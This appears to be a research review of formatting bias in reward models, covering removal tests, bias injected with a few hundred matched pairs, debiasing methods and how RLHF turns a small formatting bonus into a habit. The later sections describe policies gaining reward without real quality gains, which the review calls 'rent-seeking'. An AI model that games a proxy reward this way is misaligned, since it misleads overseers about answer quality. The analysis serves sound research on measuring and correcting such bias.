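The gap for bold is widest in AlpacaEval, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 prefers bold text. In that benchmark, GPT-4 compares answers from 258 models with answers from GPT-4 itself, so differences in model quality may confound the result. GPT-4 also labeled UltraFeedback, where the gap is only half a percentage point. For that dataset, it graded each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these criteria reduced the influence of formatting. The two datasets also contain different answers, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

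In many pairs both answers have a list or neither does, so these percentages don't show how often a list beats an answer without one. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection used to train many leading open reward models, and counted only the pairs in which one answer was structured and the other was not. The structured answer was preferred in 65.5% of those pairs.

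A simple case shows how such an imbalance becomes a score. Imagine a reward model that can detect lists and nothing else, and adds $w$ points to any answer that has one. If lists win a share $p$ of the pairs in which only one answer has a list, the Bradley–Terry formula fits the labels best when

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.655$, the bonus is 0.64 points. The reward model adds this bonus to every list, so it scores the list higher in every matched pair, although lists were preferred in only about two thirds of the labelled pairs.

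A real reward model also receives the content. If lists had won only because they came with better content, and the model could measure content perfectly, the best value of $w$ would be zero. The size of the bonus for lists after training therefore depends partly on how well the model can measure content by other means.

### Removal tests on trained models

To test finished models, Zhang and colleagues took answers that seven chat models had written to Arena prompts. For each feature, they selected 200 answers that contained it and removed it, aiming to leave everything else identical. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the original, with ties counted as half a win:

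| Evaluator | Type | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Model trained to judge pairs | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Model trained to compare pairs | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model with several sub-scores | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 77.5% | 84.0% |
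| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Score derived from a policy | 37.5% | 50.0% |

With 200 pairs, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. Six of the seven evaluators clearly preferred bold text, and five clearly preferred lists.

Two of the list results are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives different numbers. In the appendix, GPT-4 Turbo prefers the list in 44.5% of pairs, calls 53% ties and prefers the plain version in 2.5%. Counting each tie as half a win, that gives 71% instead of 75.75%. On either figure, GPT-4 Turbo often called a tie but hardly ever preferred the plain version. For Zephyr, the appendix gives lists 82% wins and no ties. This may be a copying error, because Skywork-Critic has the same share of wins for lists in that table and the paper's discussion treats Zephyr as having no preference for lists.

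Zephyr is a policy, which its developers trained directly on preference pairs with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Researchers can derive a score from such a policy by comparing the probability it gives an answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$, with the probability under the model it started from, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$:

$$R(x, y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so each asterisk adds a term. If preference training made most tokens slightly less probable, bold markers would lower the score just by adding tokens. The 37.5% result therefore doesn't show that Zephyr learned from the labels to avoid bold.

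### Do the scores match the labels?

FsfairX provides the best evidence that reward models pick up formatting from their labels, because Zhang and colleagues analysed the dataset it trained on, RLHFlow-Preference. They tested four more features besides bold and lists, including affirmative openings such as "Sure". The table puts the training data and the removal tests side by side:

| Feature | In preferred answers | In rejected answers | Ratio | Win rate with FsfairX |
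|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% | 1.74% | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 1.39 | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 1.14 | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening | 5.58% | 5.19% | 1.08 | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 0.97 | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 0.80 | 15.0% |

FsfairX favours the four features that are more common in preferred answers and disfavours the two that are more common in rejected ones. The features rank in almost the same order by win rate as by how common they are in preferred answers relative to rejected ones. That ratio predicts the size of the preference less well, since bold and lists have nearly the same ratio but win rates 27 points apart.

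Zephyr doesn't fit this pattern. It preferred answers with exclamation marks 72% of the time, although in UltraFeedback, its training data, exclamation marks are slightly less common in preferred answers than in rejected ones (22.5% against 24.0%). It showed no preference for or against lists, which are clearly more common in UltraFeedback's preferred answers. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe Zephyr's preferences for exclamation marks and links as consistent with UltraFeedback.

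### Agreement with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork collection, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three models used as judges. They report an 89.5% preference for the structured version of an answer. As in the example with one weight, this preference is far more consistent than in the training labels, where it was 65.5%.

People largely shared the preference. Three participants judged each pair, and the reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of the structure pairs, compared with more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. If the 89.5% and 15% figures describe the same models, the majority must have favoured structure in between 75% and 95% of pairs. That is well above the 57% of verdicts in which Soumik's two annotators favoured markdown. Part of the difference may come from the majority vote, which makes a moderate preference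 look more consistent, and from the instruction to pay attention to formatting.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the features they studied have an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Those averages cover length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, so they are weak evidence about lists in particular. The reward models agreed with people most on structure.

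### Adding a few hundred biased pairs

Comparing datasets with finished models can't rule out other causes, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the training data themselves. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback whose grades differed by more than a set threshold, and deleted the examples that contained the feature under study. Then they added a few matched pairs, made in the same way as the removal tests, and always labelled the version with the feature as preferred. After training a new reward model on each mixture, they repeated the removal test:

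| Matched pairs added | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The two columns come from separate experiments. In another run, a mixture with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs produced both preferences at once, at 83% for bold and 80% for lists.

If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs, they correspond to about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 added pairs. These probably made up a larger share of the data used for training, because other pairs were deleted before they were added. In a later experiment, deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data. After a cut of that size, 500 pairs would make up about 1.6% of the training set, which is still very little data for such a large change.

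About 100 pairs produced most of the preference for lists, and using ten times as many added only eight points. The preference for bold, however, changed little with 100 pairs and then rose steeply between 250 and 500. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact shape of the curves may be partly due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 57.5% in the first row that deleting formatted examples doesn't fully remove a preference for bold. With 200 test pairs, the 95% interval for that figure is about 51% to 64%, so the remaining preference could be negligible. Another of their reward models, also trained after deletion, chose bold 49% of the time.

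The test may overstate how much ordinary lists would affect the new reward models. The same process made the training and test pairs, so the models could have learned to recognise traces of the editing as well as the absence of a list.

### Why matched pairs teach so efficiently

Most of the other 99% of the training data carried no information about the feature, because a reward model can't learn whether bold text is good or bad from a pair in which neither answer contains it. After the deletions, the added pairs supplied practically all the evidence about the feature, and they all pointed in the same direction.

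Matched pairs also leave only one explanation for the label. Suppose a reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of features, $R = \sum_k w_k f_k$. After each pair, training changes the weight of feature $k$ in proportion to

$$\left[1 - \sigma(R_w - R_l)\right]\left(f_{k,w} - f_{k,l}\right)$$

where $w$ marks the preferred answer and $l$ the rejected one. The first factor is the gap between outcome and prediction, as in the Arena regression. The second is the difference between the two answers in that feature.

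In an ordinary pair, the preferred answer might have a list and also be more accurate. If accuracy puts it two points ahead, the first factor is $1 - \sigma(2)$, or 0.12, and the weights for accuracy, length and lists all change. In a matched pair, a model that ignores lists gives both versions the same score. The first factor is then 0.5, about four times as large, and only the weight for lists can change.

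A neural reward model starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of markdown. *SteerRM* found an internal feature for bold markers, which suggests that reward training only needs to connect an existing detector for bold text to the score, rather than build a new one.

In unfiltered data, examples in which a formatted answer lost would counteract the added pairs, but the added pairs could still matter when a feature is rare. In UltraFeedback, bold text appears in 3.15% of the preferred answers and 2.62% of the rejected ones, so among its 61,135 pairs, those with bold only in the preferred answer outnumber those with bold only in the rejected one by about 320. Adding 500 matched pairs would more than double that lead.

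### When formatting outweighs content

A bonus for lists changes the result only when the plain answer would otherwise have won by less than the bonus. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, but ranked a formatted version of A above B. In one, the question is how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers give the correct length, about 148.5 metres, and Zhang and colleagues consider B slightly more rigorous. Adding bold to A put it ahead, but the bold only had to outweigh a small difference in presentation and rigour.

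The other question asks who will say the last word at the end of the world, and what it will be. Answer A gives several imagined possibilities, such as a scientist saying "Oops", while B discusses religion and literature. Zhang and colleagues think B has more depth, though someone who wanted an imaginative reply could reasonably prefer A. The version of A with bold text and a numbered list leaves out a sentence about the scientist, so extra length can't explain why it won. Because the two examples were selected, they show that such reversals happen but not how often.

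### Correct and incorrect answers in three styles

Liu and colleagues measured reversals with *RM-Bench*, a set of 1,327 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. For general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then one with deliberate factual errors, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled many answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text and detailed markdown.

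An incorrect answer can differ from the correct one by a single word. In one pair, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect answer raised its score to 4.66.

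Pairing three versions of the better answer with three of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call three of them "easy", because the better answer has the more elaborate style. In the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the worse answer has the more elaborate style. These are five of the nearly 40 models they tested, with the percentage of comparisons in which the better answer scored higher:

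| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward had the best average in the benchmark, but its accuracy fell by 28 points when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. On these hard comparisons, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A reward model that ignored style and couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones would score about 50%, so these results show that Skywork-Reward consistently preferred the more elaborate answer. SOLAR was an exception and was slightly more accurate when the better answer was plainer.

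Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models behave like "style preference models". The results support this for style in general but don't show how much markdown contributes. Two of the three hard comparisons are between a concise answer and a detailed one, and for general questions the concise answers have 40 tokens while the detailed ones have 406 or 489. Only the third compares detailed plain text with detailed markdown, and the markdown answers are longer there too.

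Code comes closest to a fair test of markdown because its two detailed styles are nearly the same length. A separate accuracy figure for the comparison between those two styles would be more informative about formatting than the combined "hard" score. *AdaJudge* (2026), a newer approach to reward modelling, uses the same nine comparisons and three groups, so its hard score also combines the effects of length and markdown.

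Liu and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts policy performance by comparing four reward models and the policies trained with them. Policies whose reward models did better on hard comparisons in general chat had smaller score drops when another benchmark adjusted for length and markdown. This suggests that a reward model's weakness on hard comparisons carries over to the policy trained with it, although four reward models are a small sample.

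### Separating formatting from quality with two scores

Training a reward model to reduce some biases can strengthen others. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to reduce several biases, but not formatting in particular. In the removal tests, the win rate for bold fell from 95.5% with FsfairX to 77.5% with OffsetBias, while the win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

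Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a correction aimed directly at formatting. The method comes from *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which used it to stop reward models from favouring long answers. The reward model gets two output layers, or heads, which share the rest of the network. One head produces a score for quality, $r^A$, and the other a score for formatting, $r^D$. Training works like this:

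1. The model adds the two scores together and learns to predict which answer people preferred from the sum. Formatting can therefore still help to explain the labels.
2. A program counts the bold words or list items in every answer in the batch. Call this count $n$.
3. A second penalty discourages any correlation between the quality score and $n$, and encourages a positive one between the formatting score and $n$.
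4. After training, the developer discards the formatting head and uses only the quality score.

The second penalty is

$$L_C = \left|\rho(r^A, n)\right| - \rho(r^D, n)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If the quality score is unrelated to the count and the formatting score follows it perfectly, the penalty is $0 - 1 = -1$. If the heads have swapped roles, it is $1 - 0 = 1$. The total loss adds this penalty to the ordinary one, once for the preferred answers and once for the rejected ones, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 or 0.2.

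Suppose a formatted answer with a mistake scores 0.9 for quality and 0.8 for formatting, while a correct plain answer scores 1.2 and 0.1. When the two scores are added, the formatted answer ranks higher, 1.7 to 1.3. Discarding the formatting head leaves only the quality scores, so the correct answer ranks higher, 1.2 to 0.9.

In both the 2024 preprint and the 2025 conference version, Zhang and colleagues say they used only $r^D$ for evaluation, almost certainly meaning $r^A$. Training pushes $r^D$ to rise with the number of bold words or list items, so formatted answers should win nearly every removal test under that score, but their reported win rates are close to 50%. *ODIN*, which shares Lichang Chen as an author with this paper, also keeps the quality head and discards the other.

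Every answer has a length, but many contain no bold text. At UltraFeedback's rate of about 3%, a batch of 128 preferred answers would include only about four with bold, and correlations based on so few are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the training pairs by whether they contained the feature, and skipped the second penalty in batches without it.

### What the correction costs

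The next table gives the remaining preference for each feature and the accuracy on four parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. "Grouped" means training used the grouped batches.

| Training | Bold | Lists | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Two heads, bold, λ = 0.1 | 56.0% | – | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
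| Two heads, bold, λ = 0.1, grouped | 54.5% | – | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Two heads, lists, λ = 0.1, grouped | – | 54.0% | 98.4 | 72.9 | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Two heads, both, λ = 0.2, grouped | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

With grouped batches, the two-head method almost eliminated the preferences for bold text and lists. Correcting for both features lowered accuracy by about one point on Chat and raised it by nearly five on Reasoning. Without grouping, correcting for bold lowered accuracy on Chat by 14 points. Correcting for lists lowered it much less, probably because lists are far more common.

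Zhang and colleagues removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, to keep formatting from influencing the test. The accuracy figures therefore leave out the cases where a correction is most likely to do harm, and they can't show whether the corrected model undervalues an answer whose list is useful.

The second penalty also removes more than the formatting effect. If answers with lists contain better advice on average, a score that measured only the advice would still correlate with the number of list items, and the penalty would lower the scores of those answers. If it lowered them enough, lists would lose most removal tests. They won 53% to 57% of the time in all the two-head runs, so there is no sign of an effect that large. A win rate near 50% could still result from a bonus on some questions and a deduction on others.

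A score labelled "quality" can still depend on style. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. When Liu and colleagues plotted both, the correctness score clearly separated better answers from worse ones only on safety questions. In mathematics and code, the two groups overlapped heavily.

Zhang and colleagues also used their corrected reward model to rank eight language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first and a GPT-4-based system rose from seventh to third, while all four Llama models fell. The paper includes no check of the new ranking against an independent measure of quality.

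### Deleting the formatted pairs

Deleting every training pair that contains bold text or a list is simpler, and it reduced the preferences just as well. But it removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by about six points on average. Without grouping, the two-head correction for bold was even less accurate than deletion.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the smaller dataset. That seems likely, but answers with lists may also cover different subjects from answers without them. Deleting a random 57% of the pairs would show how much of the loss comes from size alone.

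### Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers can add pairs that contradict the bias instead of deleting data. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate a feature and labelled the rewrites as rejected. Further training on these pairs reduced reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and overall accuracy on RewardBench held steady.

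These are averages over several features, and the method may not suit lists. Most participants preferred the structured version, so a label that always rejects it would contradict them. Such labels make more sense for vagueness, where reward models and people disagreed in more than half the pairs. For lists, labelling the two versions as a tie would teach a reward model to ignore the layout without teaching it to dislike lists.

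*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses ties in a method called Crome, which doesn't require developers to know in advance which superficial features a reward model favours. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The better version in each pair gets the "preferred" label, which teaches the reward model to respond to content.

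To discourage attention to everything else, Crome takes two existing answers and pairs them with an unrelated question. Two answers about sleep, one in bullets and one in prose, might appear under a question about changing a tyre. Neither is any use there, so the label is a tie. A common penalty for a tie, with $d$ as the difference between the two scores, is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

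The loss is smallest when $d = 0$, so it penalizes a reward model that gives the bullets extra points. Before training, Crome discards the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already confidently gets right.

According to the paper's abstract, Crome improves average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. The introduction gives 4.5% in one place and 5.4% in another. The largest gains are 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning.

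RewardBench is a poor test of the effect of formatting because the two answers in each pair are seldom formatted differently. Zhang and colleagues found that in three of its four parts, fewer than 5% of pairs had a list in one answer but not the other. In the safety part, 12% did, and the list was more often in the rejected answer. A reward model that stopped favouring lists might therefore do better on safety, but lists could account for only part of a 13% gain.

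A reward model could also learn from the tied pairs only to give equal scores to irrelevant answers, and still add points for bullets when the answer fits the question. Removal tests on relevant answers, before and after training with Crome, would show whether this happens.

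## How training turns a formatting reward into a habit

A reward model that gives bulleted answers higher scores affects users only once a developer trains a policy with it. Even a bonus for bullets that is small compared with the reward for better content can change most of the policy's answers, because many policies already use bullets in some answers and training only has to make them more frequent.

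### From a small bonus to most answers

Developers rarely train a policy on reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\right)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the starting model rarely produced. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.

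The best possible policy under this formula is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If formatted answers score $d$ points more than plain ones but are otherwise equal, the odds of a formatted answer are multiplied by $e^{d/\beta}$.

Suppose the starting model formats 30% of its answers to a prompt, formatting adds 0.1 points, and $\beta$ is also 0.1. The odds of formatting start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying them by $e$ gives 1.17, or a share of 54%. The policy stops there because further formatting would increase the penalty more than the reward. Going from 30% to 54% adds 0.024 points of average reward and 0.012 of penalty. Formatting every answer would add 0.07 points of reward and 0.12 of penalty.

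With a smaller penalty weight, the same bonus has a much larger effect:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Formatted share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.05 | 76% |
| 0.02 | 98% |

The effect of the bonus depends only on its ratio to the penalty weight $\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example with a single weight, the reward model gave lists a bonus of 0.64 points. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that bonus would raise the share of answers with lists from 30% to more than 99%.

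Training also reinforces formatting more easily than improvements that the starting model seldom produces. If the model finds a correct proof in 1% of attempts, a bonus of 0.1 for correctness raises that share to only 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a model in training can change its format more easily than it can improve its content.

The formula applies to each prompt separately. A model could format 30% of its answers overall by formatting all its recipes and none of its other answers. Its answers to any one prompt would then be all formatted or all plain, so the bonus would not favor one over another.

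### Selecting answers and training on them

After injecting preferences for bold text and lists into reward models, Zhang and colleagues tested how those models affected policies. The simplest test, best-of-n selection, does not train the policy. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With the reward model that favoured both features, the share of selected answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

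These increases are modest. If every prompt had the same 42.8% chance of producing an answer with bold text, a reward model that scored only bold text would raise the share of such answers to 67% by choosing between just two candidates. Either other qualities often decided the choice, or many prompts produced only candidates with bold text or only candidates without it.

In offline DPO, the policy does learn from the choices. The starting model writes five answers to each prompt, and the reward model ranks them. The best answer, $y_w$, and the worst, $y_l$, form a training pair with the loss

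$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls when training raises the best answer's probability, relative to the starting model, more than the worst answer's. If the best answer usually has more bold text than the worst, the policy learns to use more bold text.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this on Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already used a lot of bold and lists. They trained four versions, each with a different reward model, and all four used more of both than before. One of the reward models had learned from data without any formatted examples. The researchers take this as further evidence that deleting such examples isn't enough. But this reward model may instead have favoured longer or more thorough answers, which tend to contain more formatting.

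For a second experiment, they chose a starting model that hardly ever used bold. Three methods then trained it with the reward model that favoured both features:

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
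| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Iterative DPO splits the prompts into three sets. The policy answers the first set, trains on the resulting pairs and then answers the next set in its new style. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updates the policy in smaller steps, after each batch of scored answers. Both are online methods, because the policy keeps producing new training answers as it changes.

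Iterative DPO tripled the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but raised accuracy on school mathematics by less than four points, and with PPO the mathematics accuracy fell. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2, and the win rate is adjusted for length but not for formatting, so some of the gain could come from the bold text and lists themselves. The answers may also have improved in ways that a mathematics test doesn't measure.

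Zhang and colleagues list two policies from other teams that started from the same model and used reward models trained on more preference data. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other, trained with PPO, used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. Neither team was trying to inject a preference for formatting, so ordinary preference data can also produce large increases in formatting. The difference between the two policies suggests that the reward model and training method affect which kind of formatting increases.

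### Why online training added more

Iterative DPO produced about as much formatting after one round on 20,000 prompts as offline DPO did with 60,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to exploration. An online policy keeps generating new answers, so it finds and exploits the reward model's preferences more efficiently.

The starting model rarely uses bold, which helps explain this. If 0.4% of answers contain bold, about 2% of five-answer sets include at least one such answer. Offline DPO takes all its pairs from these sets, so few pairs reflect the reward model's preference for bold. Once a first round of training has made bold more common, many more sets contain answers both with and without it, which gives the next round more evidence to learn from.

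Iterative DPO also replaced the reference model $\pi_0$ after every round, so the penalty restarted from zero each time. In the invented example, three rounds that each reach the optimum would raise the formatted share from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. With a fixed reference, the share would stay at 54% after the first round. The experiment therefore can't separate the extra formatting caused by fresh answers from that caused by the moving reference.

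The evidence that PPO adds more formatting than offline DPO is strong for bold but weak for lists. PPO produced five times as many answers with bold, but its share of answers with lists was only 2.1 percentage points higher. PPO also started with a lower penalty weight (0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO), though the two methods use the weight differently.

### Reward that better judges don't support

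More formatting isn't a problem if it makes answers better. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tried to measure how much of a policy's gain in reward comes without a matching gain in quality. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against small reward models, called proxies. They also scored the answers with two larger reward models, whose average they call the gold reward and treat as true quality. After putting both on a common scale, they define the rent of an answer as

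$$\rho(x,y) = z_p(x,y) - z_g(x,y)$$

where $z_p$ is the proxy's score and $z_g$ is the gold score. The term comes from economics, where rent-seeking means gaining income without creating anything of value.

Wang and colleagues stripped the formatting from answers and scored them again to measure how much of the rent came from formatting. When both the policy and the proxy were Qwen models, formatting accounted for 35% of the rent gained during training. With a Llama policy and the Qwen proxy, the figure was 8%. With a Llama proxy, it was at most 4%, whichever policy they trained. The two proxies were equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, at 79.8%, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether a reward model will encourage empty formatting.

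The policy learned this behaviour over time. In the all-Qwen runs, formatting's share of the rent was −20% after 100 training steps, meaning the gold models scored the formatting higher than the proxy did. By step 600, the share had risen to 35%. Best-of-n selection from the same starting policies produced no rent from formatting, even with 256 candidates per prompt.

The gold reward also comes from language models. Separate judge models agreed with it on about 86% of pairs, but no human readers took part. If the gold models overvalue formatting, the true rent is larger than these figures. If they undervalue it, some of what the paper counts as rent is a real benefit to readers.

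### Forecasting how much formatting will change

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same testbed to study whether developers can predict how a policy will respond to a change in its reward model. Zixiao Wang is the first author of both papers, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. But it provides the strongest causal evidence on formatting and training, because the researchers directly changed the reward for formatting and compared the results with a control.

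They tried two ways of making the forecast. The first uses deletion prices. The price of feature $k$ is the average result of a removal test:

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}\left[z(x,y) - z(x,y^{-k})\right]$$

where $y^{-k}$ is the answer without the feature. If a new reward model has a higher price for headers than the old one, the forecast is that headers will increase. This forecast also allows for features that tend to occur together.

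The second forecast needs no deletions. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and both the old and the new reward model score them. The predicted change in the average amount of feature $k$ is

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k, \Delta r)\right]$$

Here $f_k$ is the amount of the feature in an answer, and $\Delta r$ is the new score minus the old one. The covariance is taken across answers to the same prompt, and is positive if answers with more headers tend to have larger score increases. The coefficient $\kappa$ reflects how far training moves the policy, and equals $1/\beta$ if training reaches the optimum.

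In the invented example, where 30% of answers are formatted and formatting adds 0.1 points to the reward, the covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.021$. Dividing this by the penalty weight of 0.1 gives a predicted rise of 21 percentage points, to 51%. The exact answer was 54%, because the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes.

To test the forecasts, Wang and colleagues started from six policies that had already trained for 600 steps. Their answers contained a lot of markdown, averaging 16.5 headers and bold spans and 15.5 list markers in about 500 tokens.

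They then built nine versions of the reward model by adding matched pairs for each feature to its training data. In the control version, which they call a placebo, the labels reproduced the original reward model's preferences. In the other eight, they shifted the labels to raise or lower the reward for headers and bold, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources. For example, if the original reward model was indifferent between the two versions of an answer, the control label gave the formatted one a 50% chance of winning. The largest upward shift raised that chance to 98%.

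The researchers trained each of the six policies for another 200 steps with each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs. They fixed their forecasts before the first run. Two of the eight altered reward models led to answers so long that 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit, so the researchers excluded both models from the main analysis under a rule they had set in advance.

The other six reward models gave 24 changes to predict, one for each of the four features. For 20 of these, the covariance forecast had the same direction for all six starting policies, and it was right every time. Deletion prices also predicted 20 directions out of 20. The methods differed in how well they predicted the size of the changes:

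| Feature | Change explained by covariance | Change explained by deletion prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three together | 82% | 50% |

Deletion tests did better for headers and bold, and almost all of their overall disadvantage comes from length. A reward model trained to favour headers may also give higher scores to the long answers in which headers usually appear. Deleting the hash marks can't detect this, because the answer stays almost the same length. A deletion test can therefore measure the effect of formatting correctly and still miss much of what a policy will learn.

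Wang and colleagues fitted one value of $\kappa$ per feature to the results, so the 82% figure shows how well the forecast captured the relative sizes of the changes, not whether it predicted each size in advance. A stricter test kept those values fixed and replaced the original reward model, trained on 3,000 preference pairs, with three trained on 20,000 or 80,000. The covariance forecast explained 66% of the change and got all seven stable directions right. Formatting, length and the gold reward rose with all three replacements, so better reward models can still encourage more formatting.

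### Where the forecast stops working

Training didn't reach the penalty formula's optimum. With $\beta$ at 0.005, the formula gives a $\kappa$ of 200, but the fitted values after 200 steps were between 41 and 49. In longer runs with different penalty weights, the amount of formatting levelled off below the predicted optimum. The formula explains why small bonuses matter, but its percentages would have overstated the change in these runs.

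Lowering the reward for formatting had less predictable effects than raising it. With two reward models that lowered the reward for headers and bold text, the policies removed this formatting two to three times as fast as forecast and were still removing it at step 200. In a later test that compared an increase and a cut of equal size, the policies clearly responded more to the cut at only one of three penalty weights.

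Short trials can also mislead. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the six reward models almost perfectly by their effect on rent, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the correlation had reversed to −0.77. This reversal didn't occur with the three larger replacements.

All these policies have 1.7 billion parameters and learned from small reward models on English prompts. The forecasts also hold with a second training algorithm, but results could differ for larger models.

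### What happens when all the formatting goes at once

Wang and colleagues also measured how two kinds of formatting combine. They deleted headers and bold, list markers, or both from 18,537 answers that contained both kinds. The table shows the average drop in score, in standard deviations:

| Deleted | Drop in proxy score | Drop in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 0.174 | 0.313 |
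| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 |

Deleting everything at once lowers the proxy score by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the combined drop of 0.202 from the single deletions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward model treats headers and lists as substitutes, so bullets add little to an answer that already has headers.

However, the third deletion changed more than the first two combined. The paper's appendix explains that when the researchers deleted all the formatting, they also joined the lines of each list into one paragraph. Deleting only the list markers left each item on its own line. The extra drop of 0.283 could therefore come from the lost line breaks, from an interaction between headers and lists, or from both. Deleting all the markers but keeping the line breaks would separate these explanations.

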